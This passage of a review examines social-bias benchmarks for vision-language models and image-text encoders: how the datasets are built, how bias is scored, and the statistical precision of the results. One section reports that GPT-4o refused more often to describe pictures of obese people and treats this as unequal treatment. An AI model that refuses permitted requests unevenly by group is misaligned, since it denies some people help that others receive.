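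A model may be justified in using such clues, since a man in an agbada, a wide Nigerian robe, is some evidence that a street is in Nigeria, especially if little else in the scene identifies the place. The mistake is to give the clue too much weight when the scene contains better evidence. A visitor in front of the Eiffel Tower, for example, should not change the predicted region, whatever the visitor looks like. Yet even in pictures with a recognisable landmark, adding a person moved GeoCLIP's guess out of the correct region in 26% of the cases it had originally got right, compared with 33% where there was no landmark.

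### From rare groups to suitable photographs

The three datasets edit different parts of the picture, and different things hold them back.

| | FOCUS | Cultural Counterfactuals | GeoBiaset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from real photographs | The whole scene | The setting | The setting |
| Changed within a set | The face | The setting | The added person |
| Matched sets | 48 | 10,331 | 329 |
| Edited images per set | 10 | 3, 6 or 8 | 28 |

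The need to choose photographs by hand is the main limit on the size of FOCUS and GeoBiaset. Cultural Counterfactuals has far more sets because it takes places from datasets that already had labels, but it can only cover settings that have been photographed and labelled and that a model can recognise behind a person. The quality of the editor affects all three datasets, but with retries it limits their size less than it limits how far the results can be trusted.

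Editing has made it easy to add groups to a dataset. GeoBiaset, for example, has 28 versions of every scene. Adding concepts is still laborious because each one needs its own photographs. A team can test models released since these tests, including successors to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same pictures without re-editing them.

Recreating CMSC's test set by editing real photographs would take 432 photographs and about 12,100 edits, given its 18 concepts, 28 groups and 24 images per cell. If an editor could change age as reliably as race and gender, the edits would take around 13 hours at GeoBiaset's speed. Finding the photographs would be much harder, because each concept would need 24 and some concepts, such as being a good student, are hard to show in a photograph.

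## Asking about many concepts with the same pictures

A test can cover good students without a picture of one. Researchers can show a model a plain portrait and ask whether the person is a good student or a bad one, then use the same portrait to ask about honesty or wealth. The number of concepts then drops out of the image count and moves into the number of responses:

images = portraits per group × groups

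responses per model = images × questions × repetitions

Researchers had already used the same pictures to test image-text encoders on many concepts, with captions instead of questions. For example, they paired FairFace's cropped faces with the names of professions.

Putting the concept in the question instead of the picture changes what a test measures. If a picture shows a woman in scrubs, a model has some evidence that she is a nurse, and the test is whether it treats the same evidence differently for a man. A plain portrait contains no such evidence, so the best reply is usually that the model can't tell from a face. If the model answers anyway, the test shows which groups it tends to associate with the concept. A model could associate doctors with men on plain portraits and still recognise every woman with a white coat and a stethoscope as a doctor, so a researcher may need both kinds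 of test.

### Twenty-five judgments about each face

For *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces with Google's Imagen 4. The faces cover three ages, two genders, five ethnicities and three body types, and all have a neutral expression and a white background. They then edited each face about 50 times, changing one feature each time, such as the hairstyle, glasses or clothes, to produce about 25,000 images. They checked 90% of the images by hand, judged 98% of those acceptable and regenerated the rest.

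Six open models had to choose between two descriptions of each person. The 25 pairs of descriptions included "competent" or "incompetent", "loyal" or "disloyal", "wealthy" or "poor", and "home owner" or "renter". Ten pairs concern personality, the kind of concept that SocialCounterfactuals left out because Stable Diffusion drew it badly.

Each model answered every question 12 times per image. With 15,726 images and 25 pairs in the test, that makes about 4.7 million judgments per model and 28.3 million in all. A 26th pair would need no new images, but it would add about 189,000 judgments per model. Using all 25,000 images would have taken 7.5 million judgments per model, so Kolli and colleagues left out nearly 40% of the images, mainly edits that were hard to see or that resembled others.

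They calculated how often a model chose the favourable description for each group, such as young, middle-aged and elderly people. They took the standard deviation of these shares for each question and averaged it over the 25 questions. The result is zero if a model treats all groups alike, and it can't exceed 0.5. It doesn't depend on which description counts as favourable, which is useful because people can disagree about whether owning a home is better than renting one.

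| Attribute | Groups | Average score | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 0.075 | 78% |
| Body type | 3 | 0.069 | 76% |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.038 | 67% |
| Gender | 2 | 0.030 | 51% |

With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so a score of 0.030 for gender means that men and women differed by six percentage points on average. For age, a score of 0.075 would mean a gap of about 18 points between the highest and lowest of the three groups if the middle group were halfway between them. Age and body type scored higher than ethnicity and gender in all six models, and elderly and obese people tended to get the less favourable descriptions.

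These four scores compare different people, as in a balanced dataset, rather than matched images, because the edits changed people's hair and clothes but not their age, body type, ethnicity or gender. The uniform pose and background remove many of the usual confounds. But each combination of the four attributes has only five or six faces on average, and asking 25 questions about each face doesn't increase that number.

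Ethnicity or gender could also have ranked higher with a different list of pairs. None of the 25 used is about crime, childcare or science, where stereotypes about race or gender might be stronger.

The matched part of the test shows why it is useful to ask about many concepts. Averaged over all the edits, the share of favourable answers rose by about 24 points for "stylish" and 11 for "wealthy", but barely changed for "honest", "loyal" or "trustworthy". A researcher who had asked only about honesty might have concluded that appearance made little difference.

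Clothes had the largest effect. Worn or distressed clothing lowered the share of favourable answers by 15 to 17 points, depending on the person's age, while business clothes raised it by 8 to 16. However, Kolli and colleagues caution that the pictures of clothes show the whole body, while the original portraits show only the head and shoulders. Even casual clothes raised the share by 2 to 10 points, so the wider view may explain some of the effect.

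### Counting questions and counting pictures

Reusing pictures can add questions without adding concepts. In GenderBias-VL, a model is shown a person at work and chooses between the right occupation and a similar one in which the other gender predominates, such as dentist and dental hygienist. Xiao and colleagues allowed each occupation up to ten such pairings, which gave 486 in total. With these, 5,924 image pairs produced 34,581 question pairs, all about occupation.

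The extra questions showed which contrasts matter. Changing the person's gender moved the probability of the right answer by about 3 percentage points on average across the open models, but by 37 points for dentists and dental hygienists in the worst case.

PAIRS, which Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko introduced in 2024, contains synthetic images of different people in nearly the same scene. The scenes leave the concept partly open. For example, hospital scrubs limit the plausible answers, but the person wearing them might be a doctor or a nurse. Xiao and colleagues describe PAIRS as 40 images of ten ambiguous working scenes and consider it too small for firm conclusions.

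*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) lists PAIRS as having 200 images. Both creators of PAIRS worked on that paper, so the 40 images are probably only the part that shows ambiguous jobs.

In their own study, they collected over 57 million responses from five open models using only the 170,832 existing images in SocialCounterfactuals. Running five main prompts with three random seeds on each model gave 12.8 million responses. Six more prompts, including requests for five keywords about a person's trustworthiness or work ethic, added 15.4 million. About two fifths of the total came from testing whether instructions such as not to judge people by their appearance would reduce bias.

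Cost limited Howard, Fraser and colleagues to 78,000 responses per prompt from GPT-4o, a commercial model, compared with about 512,000 from each open model.

VLBiasBench, by Wang and colleagues, combines the two approaches. Its open-ended part has 29,348 questions about 27,991 images, or roughly one per image. Its multiple-choice part has 98,994 questions about 18,857 images, or about five per image. The total of 128,342 questions is therefore a poor measure of how many images the benchmark contains.

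Several teams took their questions from BBQ, a text-only bias test from 2022 with over 58,000 prompts. A typical prompt mentions two people, such as a high-school student and an older adult, and asks which one is out of touch with modern times. *SB-Bench* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) replaced the descriptions with photographs from the web. The 2025 version has 7,500 images with one question each, in nine categories and 60 subcategories.

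SB-Bench uses real photographs of two people together, so rare combinations are again a problem. For example, Narnaware and colleagues were very unlikely to find a Burmese and a Mozambican woman in one photograph. For some questions, a model could also pick the stereotypical answer from the words alone, without the picture. In one, a family needs a babysitter, and the possible answers are "the transgendered person", "the university student" and "undetermined".

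Their comparison with other benchmarks lists GenderBias-VL as having 34,581 images, but that is its number of question pairs. The dataset has 11,848 images, so the error makes it look nearly three times as large as it is.

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest image count, more than 30 million, but these images combine a much smaller set of pictures, each of a single person, placed side by side. That set has about 12,000 pictures per gender, showing people from some 160 identity groups doing 75 activities, plus about 330 plain portraits.

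These numbers imply roughly one picture for each combination of identity, gender and activity. If one portrait of a Sikh man happens to look stern, his expression will affect every comparison that uses the portrait, and having thirty million pairs won't average out the effect.

| Benchmark | Images | Questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| StylisticBias | 15,726 tested, about 25,000 made | 25 per image | 25 pairs of descriptions |
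| GenderBias-VL | 11,848 | 34,581 pairs | 177 occupations |
| VLBiasBench | 46,848 | 128,342 | 11 categories |
| SB-Bench (2025) | 7,500 | 7,500 | 9 categories, 60 subcategories |
| VIGNETTE | About 24,000, combined into over 30 million | Four types of question | 8 kinds of identity, 75 activities, 30 pairs of traits |

When a question names the concept, the picture doesn't have to show it, but the picture still has to show the group. Raj and colleagues left out identities with no visible sign, such as a woman who has had an abortion. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) dropped two of BBQ's nine categories, nationality and sexual orientation, for the same reason.

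### When a model has to choose

A stranger's portrait is no good reason to call the person honest or fraudulent, so a test that allows only those two answers may create an opinion that a model would not otherwise express. In StylisticBias, Kolli and colleagues tell the model that there is no correct answer, ask which description is closer and accept only "(a)" or "(b)". They designed this wording to discourage refusals and hedging.

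They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.2, which can exaggerate a slight preference by making a model's likelier answer even likelier. With two possible answers, this raises the odds to the fifth power. If a model would answer "competent" 55% of the time for one group and 60% for another at a temperature of 1, it will do so about 73% and 88% of the time at 0.2, so a 5-point difference becomes 15 points. The setting can also hide differences between strong preferences, because 90% and 95% both become almost 100%.

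One remedy is to include "unknown" as an answer option. Melange does this with 12,640 questions based on BBQ and ten generated images for each. Each image shows two people, and the options are the person on the left, the person on the right and "unknown", which is always correct. Unlike in the babysitter example, the options don't name the groups.

Even with this option, models often picked a person. Rezaei and colleagues tested 23 open models, which answered "unknown" on average 29 percentage points less often with pictures than with BBQ's written descriptions. When the models chose someone, about three quarters of their choices matched the stereotype, compared with the half expected by chance. Forced choice therefore can't be the only source of these opinions.

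*CSR-Bench* (2026) also reports that most models were more likely to commit to a judgment when given an image, even one irrelevant to the question. A few, such as InternVL3, showed little change or became slightly more cautious.

A model that can't make out the picture may also choose an "unknown" option and so appear fair. Rezaei and colleagues checked for this by asking models to identify the attributes shown, which the models did correctly 90% to 95% of the time. Failure to recognize the attributes therefore doesn't explain the results, but a high score could still come from a general tendency to choose "unknown".

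### When a model refuses

Refusals are a problem if they are more common for some groups. In the study by Howard, Fraser and colleagues, GPT-4o refused to give keywords for 4% to 6% of pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for the other groups in the same comparison. GPT-4o's replies were less toxic than those of the open models, partly because it refused to answer about certain people.

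Leaving out refusals can completely hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model would call 80 of 100 young people competent, but only 60 of 100 old people. If it refuses to answer in 25 of the 40 cases where it would have called an old person incompetent, 60 of the remaining 75 answers are favourable, so both groups score 80%.

Kolli and colleagues excluded refusals and unclear answers from their averages. Discouraging refusals in the prompt means fewer responses are excluded, but makes the test less like an ordinary conversation. It would be better to report each group's refusal rate alongside the answers, since refusing more often to help with pictures of obese people is itself unequal treatment.

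### Answer order and wording

Some models' answers depend more on the order of the options than on the picture. When Xiao and colleagues swapped the two occupations, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, changed by nearly 96 points. The model was right almost every time with the correct answer in one position, and about 4% of the time with it in the other. Its measured gender bias was only 1.85 points, but a model that almost always picks the same position has little chance to show bias.

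Kolli and colleagues therefore used four arrangements of the descriptions and letters, with three random seeds for each. A model that always answers "(a)" then chooses each description half the time, so its preference for a letter isn't counted as bias. It also scores zero for bias on every attribute. Swapping the answers prevents false findings of bias, but can't show how such a model would treat people if its answers depended on who was pictured.

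Position has a smaller effect on how often models abstain. In Melange, models chose "unknown" 67% of the time when it was the last answer and 61% or 62% of the time when it was first or second. BBQ already spreads "unknown" almost evenly across the three positions, so the effect largely cancels out.

All 12 versions in StylisticBias use the same sentence, so neither swapping nor repetition accounts for the effect of wording. Howard, Fraser and colleagues found large differences when they varied the prompts. They scored each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the most and least toxic replies in each matched set. For the open model BakLLaVA, on sets that varied gender and physical features, one set in ten had a gap of at least about 0.10 when the prompt asked for a description of the image, and at least 0.49 when it asked for five keywords about the person's personality.

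The models' ranking also depended on the prompt. On pictures that varied race and gender, BakLLaVA had the largest average gap of the five open models when asked for a person's characteristics, but the smallest when asked about work ethic.

Researchers can be tempted to choose the wording that produces the most bias. Wang and colleagues first asked models to imagine a story based on an image, but most models described the image instead. The final prompt told models to use the person's racial information, for example, and said it was best for the answer to have "a certain emotional tendency". This wording makes differences easier to measure, but the results then show how models respond when encouraged to answer this way.

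Howard, Fraser and colleagues defend artificial questions by arguing that a gap between matched people is a sign of bias even if no answer can be accurate. The same argument applies to CMSC's smiles. The researchers asked models to rate people's job performance from a picture, a use they advise against. The models gave most groups similar ratings, and obese people were the main exception. But the gap on one question doesn't show how large it would be on another.

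Changing the question can even reverse which groups appear to be at a disadvantage. In VIGNETTE, Raj and colleagues asked three models which of two people had a trait and, separately, which one to select for a role. The models rated handsome and attractive people low on competence but chose them more often. They strongly stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people in the trait questions but also selected them frequently.

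### From portraits to ordinary use

People rarely ask a model whether the person in a studio portrait is loyal. They are more likely to upload a holiday picture or a job application, which gives the model other information to use. On FOCUS, GPT-5 showed much less bias when it had a biography as well as a face.

Raj and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on portraits, and their own images show people cooking, programming or praying. They still use plain portraits for the trait questions, because an activity could legitimately justify a model's answer. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a controlled setting and may not carry over to everyday photographs.

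Howard, Fraser and colleagues checked their findings on the real photographs in PATA. BakLLaVA again produced the most toxic text, and pictures of Black people again tended to draw the most toxic replies. This suggests that the synthetic images didn't cause the pattern, but PATA has no matched sets, so it can't show how much of the pattern was due to race.

News photographs are closer to what people share. *Bias in the Picture* (2025) uses 1,343 pairs of these photographs and questions, and finds that models are especially sensitive to cues about gender and occupation. In StylisticBias, however, gender had the smallest effect of the four attributes. The questions or the models may explain this difference, but so could the photographs, since news pictures often show what people are doing as well as what they look like.

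## How bias is scored and how many images it takes

Researchers summarize a model's responses to thousands of pictures in a few numbers. The most common score for image search is high even for a model that picks pictures at random, so some published results overstate bias. The number of images a test needs depends on the score and on whether the pictures are matched.

### Accuracy gaps and within-set differences

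When each picture has a right answer, researchers can compare a model's accuracy for each group. *VisoGender* defines the gap as accuracy for men minus accuracy for women, so a negative gap means more mistakes about men. On pictures of one person, CLIP chose the right pronoun 92% of the time with a gap of −14 points, or about 85% for men and 99% for women.

Matched sets allow a closer comparison. For each scene, researchers subtract one version's score from the other's, then average over all the scenes:

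within-set difference = score with the man − score with the woman, in the same scene

The score might be an encoder's rating of the caption "a doctor", a suggested salary, or 1 if the model answers "doctor" and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging the score differences between paired images gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's, but usually with a much smaller margin of error.

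### Skew in search results

A search for "a doctor" has no single right answer, so the question is whether the results favour some groups. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi proposed a score for this in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which dealt with LinkedIn's search for job candidates. It compares a group's share of the top K results with the share it should have:

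Skew@K = ln(actual share / expected share)

A Skew of zero means the group has its expected share, and 0.69 means it has twice that share. MaxSkew@K is the highest Skew of any group, and MinSkew@K is the lowest. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes MaxSkew as still popular for measuring bias in retrieval.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of doctors from four groups, and an encoder returns eight pictures:

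| Group | Pictures | Actual share | Expected share | Skew@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4 | 50% | 25% | 0.69 |
| White women | 2 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Black men | 2 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Black women | 0 | 0% | 25% | −∞ |

MaxSkew@8 is 0.69. MinSkew is minus infinity whenever a group is missing from the top K results, which is a good reason to report MaxSkew instead. Both depend on K, a drawback Berg and colleagues point out in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022). If the next four results were all Black women, MaxSkew@12 would fall to 0.29.

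For models that generate text, Cheng and colleagues apply the same logarithm to the chosen labels. For each concept, they take the highest Skew among 11 groups (two genders, seven races and two ages), then average these values over the concepts to get MaxSkew@C.

In a set balanced by race, a group's share can rise at most sevenfold, so this score can't exceed 1.95 with natural logarithms or 2.81 with base 2. Yet the reported score for LLaVA-7B on the education concepts is 3.98. The score for old people and belligerence has the same kind of discrepancy.

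### What a random search would score

Howard and colleagues tested six encoders on SocialCounterfactuals. For each occupation, they searched with captions that left out the attributes being tested, such as "A construction worker", and set K to the number of groups. They concluded that all six encoders showed significant skew.

The table shows the average MaxSkew for three of the models on a fifth of the occupations. Howard and colleagues give no baseline for an unbiased search, so we calculated the last column as the score a model would get by returning pictures at random from equally common groups.

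| Attributes varied | Groups | CLIP | FLAVA | ALIP | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Physical description and gender | 10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| Physical description and race | 30 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.23 |

With 12 groups and 12 results, a perfectly even search returns one picture from each group, and MaxSkew is the logarithm of the number of pictures from the most common group. In random searches, the most common group appears twice 31% of the time, three times 52% of the time, and four or more times 16% of the time, which gives an average MaxSkew of 1.02.

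CLIP and FLAVA therefore score at or below chance in every row. ALIP scores 0.30 to 0.38 above chance, far more than luck would explain over about 30 occupations. Howard and colleagues call the combination of physical description and race the most skewed for these three models, but a random search would also score highest on that combination because it has more groups.

Another of their measures, normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL), gives much the same result. It compares the mix of groups with the expected mix after each successive result, and gives the top results more weight. Howard and colleagues note that all six models score well above the ideal of zero, but no model can score zero because the first result always comes from a single group.

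With the settings used for race and gender, a search that cycled evenly through the 12 groups would score about 0.22, and a random search about 0.35. CLIP and FLAVA averaged 0.34, compared with 0.58 for ALIP, 0.71 for SLIP, 0.73 for LaCLIP and 0.77 for OpenCLIP. The evidence of bias is strong for the last four.

Ignoring the baseline also distorts comparisons between datasets. CLIP's MaxSkew is 0.27 on VisoGender and higher on SocialCounterfactuals, which Howard and colleagues take as a sign that their dataset reveals more bias. But VisoGender has only two groups, with ten men and ten women to choose from in each occupation. A random search would average a MaxSkew of 0.28 for the top five results and 0.15 for the top ten. The six encoders in *VisoGender* scored 0.27 to 0.33 for the top five and 0.16 to 0.20 for the top ten, so most of the MaxSkew measured there could be due to chance.

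Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many scores that summarise differences between groups have this fault. Chance makes some groups look better than others, and the score counts this as disparity. For the variance between groups, they worked out how large the error is:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' scores

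Lum and colleagues simulated a model with exactly 80% accuracy for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups was zero, but none of the 1,000 uncorrected 95% intervals included zero. Small groups make the measured accuracies noisy, and the resampling used to compute the intervals adds more noise. After the researchers subtracted both kinds of noise, 99.7% of the intervals included zero. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) finds that small samples also distort other common fairness measures.

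### Biases that MaxSkew can miss

A score equal to chance doesn't show that CLIP is unbiased. The chance baseline assumes that a search picks each picture independently, but the pictures in a matched set are nearly identical. If an encoder responds mainly to the scene, it will rate all 12 versions of the best-matching scene almost equally and return them together. Each group then appears once, so MaxSkew is zero.

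A random search would score zero about once in 18,600 attempts, yet CLIP and FLAVA both scored zero on several occupations. Howard and colleagues found no zeros for SLIP, so these zeros didn't come from occupations with only one surviving set, where SLIP would have scored zero too.

CLIP's average may therefore combine occupations where it returned whole sets with others where it favoured certain groups. Shuffling the group labels within each set and recalculating the score many times would give a better baseline, because this keeps the similar pictures together.

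Scores that show which gender is favored can also detect bias that MaxSkew misses. Bias@K is the number of men minus the number of women in the top K results, divided by K. Its average over the occupations was 0.50 for OpenCLIP (about three quarters men), 0.47 for LaCLIP and 0.41 for SLIP. CLIP averaged −0.12, a slight bias toward women. With about 150 occupations, a random search would usually average between −0.05 and 0.05, so this bias is probably real even though CLIP's MaxSkew is no higher than chance.

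On VisoGender's photographs of two people, CLIP was biased in the opposite direction, with a Bias@10 of 0.16. The two datasets differ in their occupations, pictures and captions, so the direction of the bias may depend on any of these.

Howard and colleagues also broke down the results of a search for "doctor". SLIP, OpenCLIP, LaCLIP and ALIP strongly favoured men, but OpenCLIP favoured Asian men and the other three favoured Indian men. CLIP returned slightly more women than men. MaxSkew can't distinguish these patterns, because it measures the size of the largest advantage but not which group has it.

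CLIP returned no Black women among its 12 pictures. This would be worrying in a long list of results, but with so few pictures it is weak evidence of bias. A random selection of 12 would miss any particular group 35% of the time, and would miss about four of the 12 groups on average.

### What more images per cell buy

VisoGender's one-person scenes include five pictures for each occupation and gender, so accuracy can only move in steps of 20 points. A model that is right 80% of the time for both men and women would still, by chance, show a gap of at least 20 points in about two thirds of the occupations and at least 40 points in more than a fifth. *VisoGender* reports that BLIP-2 had no gap for doctors or lawyers, but each occupation has only 15 pictures per gender, even with all the scenes combined.

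Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard margin of error for accuracy:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent pictures. Pooling VisoGender's 23 occupations gives 115 one-person pictures per gender. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for each gender and 13 for the accuracy gap between genders.

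Margins of error are smaller when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. CLIP's 14-point gap has a margin of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DeCLIP, another encoder, has a 6-point gap with a margin of about 9 points, so chance could explain it.

The table compares four datasets, again at 50% accuracy. The margins for cells with five or eight pictures are only rough.

| Dataset | Images per cell | Margin for one cell | Images per group, all concepts | Margin for one group |
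|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisoGender, one-person scenes | 5 | 44 points | 115 | 9 points |
| FOCUS | 8 | 35 points | 48 | 14 points |
| CMSC test set | about 24 | 20 points | about 430 | 5 points |
| SocialCounterfactuals, race and gender | about 50 | 14 points | 7,936 | 1 point |

SocialCounterfactuals can measure a model's overall accuracy for Latina women very precisely, but its accuracy for Latina electricians only to within about 14 points. Halving that margin to 7 points would take four times as many images, or about 200 for each combination of occupation and demographic group.

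### How much matching saves

These margins treat the groups as separate samples. Matching can make a comparison between groups much more precise. Suppose a model calls the person a doctor in 70 of 100 pictures of men and 60 of 100 pictures of women. If the pictures show 200 different people in different places, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of 13 points, so it could easily be chance.

Now suppose the pictures are matched and the model gives the same answer for both versions of 88 scenes. In 11 scenes it calls only the man a doctor, and in one it calls only the woman a doctor. The gap is still 10 points, but the margin is about 6.5 points. Reaching that margin with unmatched pictures would take about 410 pictures of men and 410 of women.

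The reason is in the variance of a paired difference:

Var(average difference) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

A and B are the scores for the two versions of a scene, and n is the number of scenes. Some scenes look more like a doctor's surgery than others, which raises or lowers both scores together. The covariance term removes this shared variation. If both scores have the same variance and a correlation of r, unmatched pictures need 1/(1 − r) times as many scenes for the same precision. That is twice as many when r = 0.5 and ten times as many when r = 0.9.

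Miller uses the formula to compare two models on the same questions, but the algebra is the same for two groups in the same scenes. In his worked example, he says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of a half.

Matching doesn't remove randomness in a model's answers, so if a model gives different replies to the same picture, researchers also need to average several replies. For a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at about 4 points with pairing alone and 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking six times cuts it by five ninths, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing the variance further requires new questions or, in a bias test, new scenes.

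Detecting a small gap takes many scenes, even when the images are matched. Suppose a model labels 70% of men and 65% of women as doctors, and gives different answers for the man and woman versions of 12% of scenes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, researchers would need about 370 matched scenes, or about 1,370 men and 1,370 women in unmatched images. SocialCounterfactuals averages only about 50 race-gender sets per occupation. Each set contains six man-woman pairs, but they share a scene, so they add less information than six new scenes would.

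### Ten versions of one photograph

The pictures in a matched set are similar, which makes them useful for comparing groups but also means they are not independent observations. FOCUS has 480 images, ten versions of each of 48 photographs. If one photograph shows a cook in an expensive restaurant, all ten versions will probably get a high salary estimate. The average estimate for cooks therefore depends on eight photographs, and making 20 versions of each would barely improve it.

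If the scores within a set have a correlation of r, a set of m images is equivalent to about m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent images. At a correlation of 0.8, a set of ten is equivalent to about 1.2 independent images, and all 480 images in FOCUS are equivalent to about 59.

The MGSM test has the same structure, with 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that the standard error was 1.62 points after allowing for the repetition and 0.86 if he treated all 2,500 versions as independent, so the 2,500 versions gave about the same precision as 700 independent questions. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

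The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related items. Chen and colleagues did this with the source photographs in FOCUS. The software library *evalci* (2026) can do it automatically, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does it with paraphrases of the same question. That paper also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true margins about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as reported.

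In CMSC, precision depends on which groups researchers compare. Each concept has about 670 test images in about 95 sets, and only race varies within a set. A comparison between two races therefore has about 95 matched pairs. A comparison between men and women has about 330 images of each, but these come from only about 48 unmatched scenes per gender. CMSC therefore measures gender and age bias less precisely than its image count suggests.

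### The price of more concepts

Each extra concept also adds comparisons that could produce false alarms. Cheng and colleagues count 198 pairs in CMSC, each matching one of 18 concepts with one of 11 groups. If researchers tested each pair at the usual 5% level, an unbiased model would produce about 10 false alarms on average. SocialCounterfactuals has 1,896 pairs of an occupation and a race-gender group, so the same test would produce about 95.

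False alarms are especially likely when researchers highlight the most extreme results, as Cheng and colleagues do in their plot for LLaVA-13B. The largest of 198 scores will look striking even if all the differences are noise.

Standard corrections deal with this by requiring stronger evidence, and *evalci* offers two. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/198, the next with 0.05/197 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Either method has to include every comparison the researchers made, not just the ones they want to report.

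At a threshold of 0.05/198, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given gap takes about 2.6 times as many images per comparison as a single test would. But a dataset with one concept and 11 groups needs a correction too, and going from 11 comparisons to 198 increases the number of images per comparison by only about half. Covering 18 concepts takes more images mainly because there are 18 times as many cells to fill.

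Breadth is much cheaper if researchers want to know how a model treats a group on average, because biases vary between concepts and a few concepts may be unrepresentative. Suppose a team can make 600 matched pairs of a man and a woman, and the true gender gap varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 10 points. If single pairs are as noisy as in the example with 100 scenes, the margins would be:

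| Design | Margin for the average gap | Margin for one concept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 concepts, 100 pairs each | 8 points | 7 points |
| 60 concepts, 10 pairs each | 4 points | 21 points |

With 60 concepts, the team would measure any overall bias towards men about twice as precisely, but would learn very little about whether the model favours men as doctors.

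## What training on one concept or on many achieves

Researchers also use these datasets to make models less biased. A model may link women with nursing because its original training data show more female than male nurses. In a matched set, every group appears in every job equally often, so a person's gender no longer helps the model predict the job. Further training on such pictures, called fine-tuning, should weaken the link.

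Training needs more pictures than measurement does. A model with billions of parameters can memorise a few hundred scenes without learning anything general, and researchers can't fairly test it on the pictures they used for training. Training on four fifths of VisoGender would leave one picture per cell for testing. CMSC's training set is four times as large as its test set.

### Training on occupations alone

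Howard and colleagues held out a fifth of the occupations in SocialCounterfactuals and trained three encoders on the rest, using a separate copy of each encoder for each pair of attribute types. The table shows the average MaxSkew on the held-out occupations before and after training.

| Attributes varied | CLIP | ALIP | FLAVA | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1.02 → 0.77 | 1.40 → 1.16 | 0.98 → 0.79 | 1.02 |
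| Physical description and gender | 0.87 → 0.71 | 1.28 → 1.02 | 0.92 → 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Physical description and race | 1.19 → 0.87 | 1.55 → 1.13 | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.23 |

CLIP's race-gender score was already at chance level before training, so the meaning of its fall to 0.77 isn't clear. Most likely, CLIP became less sensitive to race and gender and so returned more versions of the same scene together. The training therefore probably worked as intended, even though the original score was not evidence of bias.

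It also reversed which gender appeared more often in CLIP's top results, a change that MaxSkew doesn't measure. On the held-out race-gender pictures, men's share of the top results rose from about 40% to about 57%.

Testing on held-out occupations is a weaker check than it sounds, because the list of 158 includes near-synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician", "lawyer" and "attorney", and "policeman" and "police officer". If the split was random, "attorney" had an 80% chance of being in the training set when "lawyer" was held out. The result shows that training carries over to other occupations, some of them nearly identical to those in the training set, but it does not show that training carries over to personality or education.

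The race-gender version of CLIP improved less on real photographs. Its MaxSkew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA. Howard and colleagues give these as reductions of 15% and 12%, but the first works out at 19%. If the VisoGender score covers the top five results, as its size suggests, its fall is equivalent to four of the 23 occupations moving from a 4–1 split to a 3–2 split, which could easily happen by chance.

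The training also lowered CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet from 59.25% to 55.38%, and by two to four points on three similar tests. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, CLIP got better at finding the right caption for a picture (67.1% to 69.2%) but worse at finding the right picture for a caption (69.4% to 67.3%). Howard and colleagues call the losses minimal and suggest that mixing in real photographs might reduce them. Four points on ImageNet seems a large loss for such a small gain on VisoGender, though it might be acceptable in a system that only searches for pictures of people.

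More images did not clearly produce more debiasing in this comparison. CLIP's score fell by 0.32 after training on roughly 20,000 images for physical description and race, and by 0.25 after training on 76,000 images for race and gender. The attributes and training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

### Eighteen concepts against occupations

The main evidence that more concepts help comes from Cheng and colleagues. They fine-tuned four open models on CMSC and, separately, on SocialCounterfactuals, then tested them on FairFace. They report that fine-tuning on CMSC reduced LLaVA-7B's bias by 64%, compared with 30% for SocialCounterfactuals, which has nearly three times as many training images.

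The 64% matches the change in MinSkew, the score for the most under-represented group, from −2.88 to −1.02. If the score uses natural logarithms, that group went from about 6% of its expected share to 36%. Training on SocialCounterfactuals gave −1.78, according to the supplement by Cheng and colleagues, a reduction of 38%, not 30%. On MaxSkew, the reductions were 25% with CMSC and 17% with SocialCounterfactuals, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures.

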